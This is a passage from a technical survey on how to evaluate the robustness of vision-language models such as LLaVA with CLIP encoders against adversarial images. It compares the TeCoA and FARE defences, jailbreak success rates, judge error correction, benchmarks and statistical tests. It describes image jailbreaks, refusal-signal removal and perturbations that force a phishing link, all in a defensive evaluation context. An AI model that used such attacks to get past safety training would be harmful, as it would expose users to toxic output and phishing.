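Even then, FARE would look worse than undefended CLIP at 128/255, with 626 toxic answers. This isn't good evidence that FARE makes the model less safe, because the attack on CLIP was clearly not the strongest possible. The same doubt applies to the best models, whose counts hardly change between 64/255 and 128/255. They may resist the larger changes, or the attack may have stopped making progress.

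At 16/255, the attack success rate against FARE is 38% in the 2024 test (15 of 40) and about 23% in the 2026 test. The 2024 test counts harmful answers to harmful requests, while the 2026 test counts toxic language. The two rates therefore don't meet the criterion of conceptual coherence, and the lower rate doesn't mean that the model became safer.

### What a fixed protocol can do

Benchmarks are meant to remove such differences by using the same prompts, attacks and judges for every evaluation. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) built MMJ-Bench because earlier work had tested image jailbreaks on different data and with different measures of success. It runs the attacks and defences through one pipeline and also measures how much a defence reduces the model's performance on normal tasks. The second measurement is essential because a model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. Only three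 of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues measured usefulness.

Attacks in the same benchmark aren't always comparable. Some image jailbreaks change pixel values within a budget, while others write part of the harmful request into the picture, as in the VLM benchmark MM-SafetyBench. A perturbation budget doesn't apply to a picture of written words. Averaging results across both kinds of attack gives a number that depends on how many of each the benchmark contains.

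Within one fixed protocol, however, ASR can be a useful relative measure even if the judge is poor. If the judge has the same error rates on models A and B, the formula for the expected ASR gives

ASR_A − ASR_B = (TPR − FPR)(α_A − α_B)

The judge's errors shrink the measured difference but keep the order, provided its TPR is higher than its FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a true difference of 20 points is measured as 12.

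The experiment by Wan and colleagues supports this defence for large differences. All eight judges scored removing the refusal signal 58 to 91 points higher than GCG, although they disagreed about which model was weaker under GCG. A developer can therefore learn a lot from an imperfect judge about whether an update has broken a model's safety training, but needs to interpret a difference of two or three points much more carefully.

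Chouldechova and colleagues object that a standard protocol doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because judges can do better on one model's answers than on another's. Evaluators can check this by having people label a random sample of answers from each model and attack. If the error rates differ, they can correct each ASR separately:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction gives 50% for both of the models that the judge had rated at 46% and 60%. It works less well for a judge that barely distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones. OpenAI Moderation had a TPR of about 27% and an FPR of about 4.5% on the labelled answers, so the formula divides by 0.23 and makes any sampling error in the ASR more than four times as large.

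## How can a defended and an undefended model be compared fairly?

Comparing a defended model with an undefended one can show what the defence contributes only if the models are otherwise the same and the attacks come about equally close to each model's true robust score. The first condition is fairly easy to meet with the most common defences for CLIP, because they change only the weights of its image encoder.

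### How TeCoA and FARE train the encoder

Both defences continue training the encoder on attacked images. Each training step runs a short PGD attack on a batch of images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, uses labelled images. With φ for the encoder, xᵢ for a training image and yᵢ for its label, it solves

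min over φ of Σᵢ max over z of −log p(yᵢ | z), with ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

where p is the probability CLIP gives to the right class prompt. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

FARE, which keeps an image's vector stable under attack, needs no labels or prompts. With φ₀ for the original encoder, it solves

min over φ of Σᵢ max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖², with ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

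Schlarmann and colleagues trained both versions for two passes over ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image. They estimated that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training.

They also describe two weaknesses in TeCoA's objective. It uses only the prompts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so image vectors can drift relative to any other text. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so training can change the length of the vectors that LLaVA receives. On clean ImageNet images, the average squared distance from the original vector was 236.9 for TeCoA trained at 2/255 and 32.7 for FARE. FARE should do well on this measure because its training minimises almost exactly this distance.

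Later defences often combine the two ideas. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), PMG-AFT trains on the task while keeping the model's predictions close to those of the original CLIP. AdvFLYP matches both predictions and features, and trains on image-text pairs from the web.

### What the training costs on clean images

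The table gives scores without any attack. The last column averages LLaVA's CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and its accuracy on two question sets.

| Encoder | ImageNet | 13 other datasets | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 76.2 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 61.6 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 71.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 55.2 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 65.0 |

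TeCoA beats the original CLIP on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet's labels. An evaluator needs a third model, trained on the same data without attacks, to separate the effect of this training from that of the defence. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which proposes a defence called TGA-ZSR, includes such a control.

The loss in clean score also depends on the task. With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA loses 3% of its score on science questions, 8% on VQAv2, 11% on COCO and 26% on TextVQA. A paper that reported clean scores for only the first two would make the loss look much smaller than it is.

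More training data can reduce the loss of clean performance from adversarial training. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA scored 121.3 on COCO with the original CLIP and 120.3 with AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder trained on attacked images from the web. But adversarial training can also greatly reduce clean performance without making the model robust. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images while keeping the original CLIP encoder, its average clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the ensemble attack still reduced its scores to zero.

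### What has to match

**Architecture and size.** Undefended models can differ widely under the same attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues combined one CLIP encoder with several language models of the same size and attacked them with APGD at 8/255. On COCO, the version with Vicuna scored 12.5 and the version with Mistral scored 28.4. If a defended model used Mistral and the undefended one used Vicuna, the defence would get credit for a difference of 16 points that exists without it. (A stronger attack might shrink this gap.)

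**Resolution.** In the same study, switching from a 224-pixel to a 336-pixel CLIP encoder raised the attacked COCO score from 6.3 to 12.5. Malik and colleagues therefore used the original code to retrain FARE and Sim-CLIP at 336 pixels, the resolution of their undefended CLIP encoder. Otherwise, the comparison would have mixed the effect of the defences with that of image size.

A defended and an undefended version of one model should clearly get the same prompts. For unrelated models, there is a good case for using the prompt each developer recommends, provided the clean and attacked tests of a model use the same one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the same prompts for all models. Llama 2 scored only 7.0 on clean COCO images because its captions were too wordy, while its chat version scored 68.3. A different prompt would probably have helped Llama 2.

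**Training data and compute.** Malik and colleagues chose AdvXLCLIP-L partly because it has the same architecture as CLIP's encoder. Its large lead over FARE under the ensemble attack is a good reason to use it, but doesn't show that FARE's objective is worse. AdvXLCLIP-L had far more adversarial training, and Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA to work with it, which FARE doesn't require.

A fair comparison tests both models on the same images, with and without the attack. Scores from different papers rarely meet this condition. Undefended LLaVA, which uses CLIP, scores 115.5 on COCO in the 2024 paper and 121.3 in the 2026 one. Subtracting the 2026 score for FARE (108.7) from the 2024 score for CLIP suggests that the defense lowers the clean score by 6.8 points, but within either paper the drop is about 13.

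The training budget needs matching too, though for two different defences there is more than one sensible way to do it.

### How much a retrained baseline can change

Mao and colleagues trained TeCoA for ten passes over the data with two PGD steps per image. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained it for two passes with ten steps per image, which gives the same total number of attack steps. They also changed the optimiser. The table compares both versions with FARE. All three defences use a smaller CLIP encoder and a training budget of 1/255, the same budget as the attack.

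| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.2% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 0.3% |
| TeCoA, original version | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% |
| TeCoA, retrained | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% |
| FARE | 62.1% | 32.9% | 60.5% | 38.0% |

FARE scores 7.5 points higher than the original TeCoA on clean ImageNet images, but 8.2 points lower than the retrained version. On clean images from the other datasets, FARE leads the original by 10.2 points and the retrained version by 7.4.

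Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that their settings don't put TeCoA at a disadvantage. The table supports this with respect to the old settings. However, they chose the learning rate by testing FARE, and preferred the value that gave better clean accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet, which is FARE's strength. A separate learning-rate search might have improved TeCoA further.

Later papers train TeCoA with different settings. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adopts the revised settings, while *AGFT* (2026) keeps the official ones. *AGFT* retunes the learning rate for PMG-AFT, however, because PMG-AFT was developed on a dataset smaller than ImageNet. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that TGA-ZSR's original settings gave inferior results on ImageNet because they were meant for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Readers therefore need to know each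 baseline's training settings as well as its name.

### Equal training budgets or equal clean scores?

A larger training budget raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy, but two defences with the same training budget can still differ in both. TGA-ZSR's clean accuracy was 3.41% lower than FARE's, and its robust accuracy was 23.84% higher. These differences alone don't show whether TGA-ZSR is the better method or whether FARE would have matched it with a larger training budget.

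The results of Schlarmann and colleagues on the 13 datasets other than ImageNet show how much the choice matters. When both defences use a training budget of 2/255, TeCoA is more accurate under attack at 4/255 (27.0% against 20.5%). But FARE is 7 points more accurate on clean images, and some of that accuracy could be traded for robustness. FARE trained at 4/255 has almost the same clean accuracy as TeCoA trained at 2/255 (61.1% and 60.0%), and is more accurate under the same attack (32.4% against 27.0%). Without PCAM, a two-class dataset on which FARE's score means little, FARE's lead under attack falls to about 3 points.

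Matching the training budget shows how each method performs under the same kind of training. Matching the clean score is more useful to someone who has already decided how much accuracy they can give up. The best approach is to train each defence at several budgets and plot clean against robust scores, but this requires several training runs per defence.

### Which undefended model?

For a defence that modifies CLIP, the natural baseline is the original CLIP. The choice of baseline is harder for models trained from scratch on attacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 defended image classifiers with that of several undefended models. On ImageNet, the defended models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than undefended models of the same architecture, but 17.9 points less accurate than the best undefended model of any kind.

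The smaller gap is the better estimate of how much performance a model loses through adversarial training. The larger gap also includes the loss from using an older or smaller architecture, which matters to a company choosing between the defended model and the best available alternative.

A baseline matched by architecture can still be approximate. For 94 of the 186 models, Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a closely related architecture. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the average gap was 17.5 points with these substitutes and 14.0 without them.

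### Points or shares?

Robustness can mean a model's score under attack or that score as a share of its clean score. The two measures can rank defences differently. The table gives LLaVA's COCO scores with encoders trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 112.4 | 2.7% |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 30.3 | 68.1 | 30.8% |
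| FARE | 109.9 | 31.0 | 78.9 | 28.2% |

Under attack, FARE scores only 0.7 points higher than TeCoA, while TeCoA keeps a larger share of its clean score. These shares are approximate because only the attacked scores come from the sample of 500 images. The transfer tests give a rough idea of the error. Attacked images computed on undefended LLaVA hardly affected the defended models, which scored 105.7 with TeCoA and 115.5 with FARE. If these scores are close to the clean scores on the 500 images, TeCoA still keeps slightly more, about 29% compared with 27% for FARE.

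The absolute score is the right measure for someone who has to use the model under attack. FARE gives them slightly better captions, and TeCoA's lower clean score doesn't change that. The share of its clean score that a model keeps under attack is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how much of the model's ability depends on features an attack can disrupt. This share should never be the only measure, because a model that gives every image the same caption keeps 100% of its score.

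Neither measure says whether the defence is worth its clean cost. That depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of the images are attacked, the average score is

(1 − q) · clean score + q · attacked score

FARE trained at 2/255 loses 5.6 points on clean images compared with the original CLIP and gains 27.9 on attacked ones, so it is the better choice if q is above 5.6 / (5.6 + 27.9), or about 17%. For FARE trained at 4/255, the threshold is 26%. TeCoA trained at 2/255 is worse than FARE on both clean and attacked images, so FARE is the better choice at any value of q.

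Few users would expect a sixth of their images to be attacked. But this calculation treats every lost point as equally bad, which is wrong when a single attacked image could send someone to a phishing site. For such threats, a defence can be worth using even if attacks are very rare.

### What "the same attack" should mean

In a fair comparison, the attacker has the same goal and budget against both models. The search settings, including the step size, number of iterations and loss, should suit each model. If an evaluator tunes these settings on the undefended model and reuses them on the defended one, some of the defended model's apparent robustness may come from a poor search.

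Schlarmann and colleagues' pipeline already works partly this way. It applies the same rule to both models and keeps attacking the images that still score well, so a defended model gets a longer attack that takes more computing time.

An evaluator can fairly try many attack settings on the test images, because every success is a real failure of the model, whereas tuning a defence on those images would be cheating. The evaluator should still try the full list of settings on every model, so that the ranking doesn't depend on which model was attacked with more effort.

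### The case for one fixed attack

The main objection to tuning the attack is that the result depends on the evaluator's skill and patience. Authors also have little incentive to search hard for attacks that break their own defence. A fixed attack is easier to reproduce and gives authors less freedom to choose a convenient test.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, takes this approach. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on every model whose weights they have (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The budget is 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. The leaderboard also marks models trained on extra data.

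A fixed attack can work well on RobustBench because the benchmark only accepts models that have useful gradients, give the same output for the same input and run no optimisation while classifying. The last two requirements exclude many test-time defences for CLIP.

For models trained with ordinary adversarial training, a fixed attack such as AutoAttack seems to be enough to measure robustness. In an early version of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the top model had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest accuracy that any evaluation had found for it was 66.56%. But another model admitted to the leaderboard, by Xiao and colleagues, had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and repeating its Square Attack component from 30 random starts lowered it to 7.4%.

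AutoAttack now warns users if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks finish. RobustBench also encourages outsiders to submit results from stronger attacks, and shows the lowest known accuracy in a separate column. This is a sensible compromise because the fixed attack makes models comparable and the extra column corrects scores that turn out to be too high.

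Generative VLMs don't seem to have an established equivalent of RobustBench, which covers only classification. Most of AutoAttack also needs a fixed list of classes. The closest thing to a standard is Schlarmann and colleagues' pipeline, which Malik and colleagues reused in 2026. But each group runs it on its own models and random sample of images, so the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable. A leaderboard would also have to standardize the prompts, reference answers and image processing, and its maintainers would have to run the attacks.

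### What small samples can show

None of the 25 attempts to make LLaVA with FARE print a particular phishing link succeeded at 2/255. If the true success rate of this attack were p, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be (1 − p)²⁵. This falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence. With all six target texts there were 150 attempts and no successes, which lowers the limit to 2%. But the lower limit applies to the average over these six texts, and one text could be much easier to force than the others. At 4/255, three of the five successes against TeCoA trained at 2/255 came from a single text.

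For a rate that isn't zero, the Wilson interval works well even in small samples. With k successes in n attempts, r = k/n and c = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[ r + c²/2n ± c · √( r(1 − r)/n + c²/4n² ) ] / (1 + c²/n)

In the jailbreak test at 16/255, LLaVA gave harmful output on 14 of 40 prompts with TeCoA and 15 of 40 with FARE. The 95% confidence interval for TeCoA's 35% rate runs from roughly 22% to 50%, so the one-prompt difference is no evidence that FARE is less safe.

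These intervals cover only the luck of the sample, not the weakness of the attack.

### Comparing models on the same images

When two models are tested on the same images or prompts, the evaluator can compare them case by case. This is usually more precise, because an image that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and such images cancel out in the comparison. Suppose that under attack, model A answers 170 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 150, a difference of 4 percentage points. If B had been tested on a separate set of 500 questions, the margin of error would be about ±5.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

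Now suppose both models had the same questions and disagreed on 40 of them, with A right on 30 and B right on 10. With b and c for these two counts and n for the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n ≈ 1.25 percentage points

The margin of error falls to about 2.5 points, and A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test uses the same idea: it ignores the cases on which the models agree and calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if each disagreement were a coin toss.

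This test needs results for individual cases, which papers often leave out. In the jailbreak test at 16/255, harmful output occurred on 24 prompts with the original CLIP and on 14 with TeCoA. These totals would result if TeCoA prevented ten of the 24 harmful outputs and caused no new ones, in which case the probability of a split this uneven by chance is 0.2%. They would also result if it prevented 20 and caused ten new ones, which raises the probability to about 10%.

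CIDEr isn't a count of right answers, so it needs a different method, the bootstrap. The evaluator draws 500 images at random from the 500 tested, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two models' scores on that draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. This reuses the existing captions, so no further attacks are needed. CIDEr's weights for rare phrases should stay fixed, since repeated images would otherwise change them. The same method gives an interval for the share of the clean score kept under attack, provided the clean and attacked scores come from the same images.

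### Variation between runs

An evaluator who keeps the worst result from several attack runs on each image should give every model the same number of runs. Croce and colleagues report how much AutoAttack's results vary with the random seed.

Results also vary between training runs. If a paper trains each defence once, a test on shared images can show that one encoder is better than the other, but not that the same method would come out ahead if both were retrained. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE with two values of weight decay, a setting that turned out to have almost no effect, and the robust scores differed by at most 0.2 points. This is a small clue that training is quite stable, though they don't say whether the two runs used different random seeds.

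Repeating the training is the only reliable way to check whether a difference in scores is due to chance. If an evaluator trains each of two defences three times and each defence's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the averages must differ by more than about 2.3 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.
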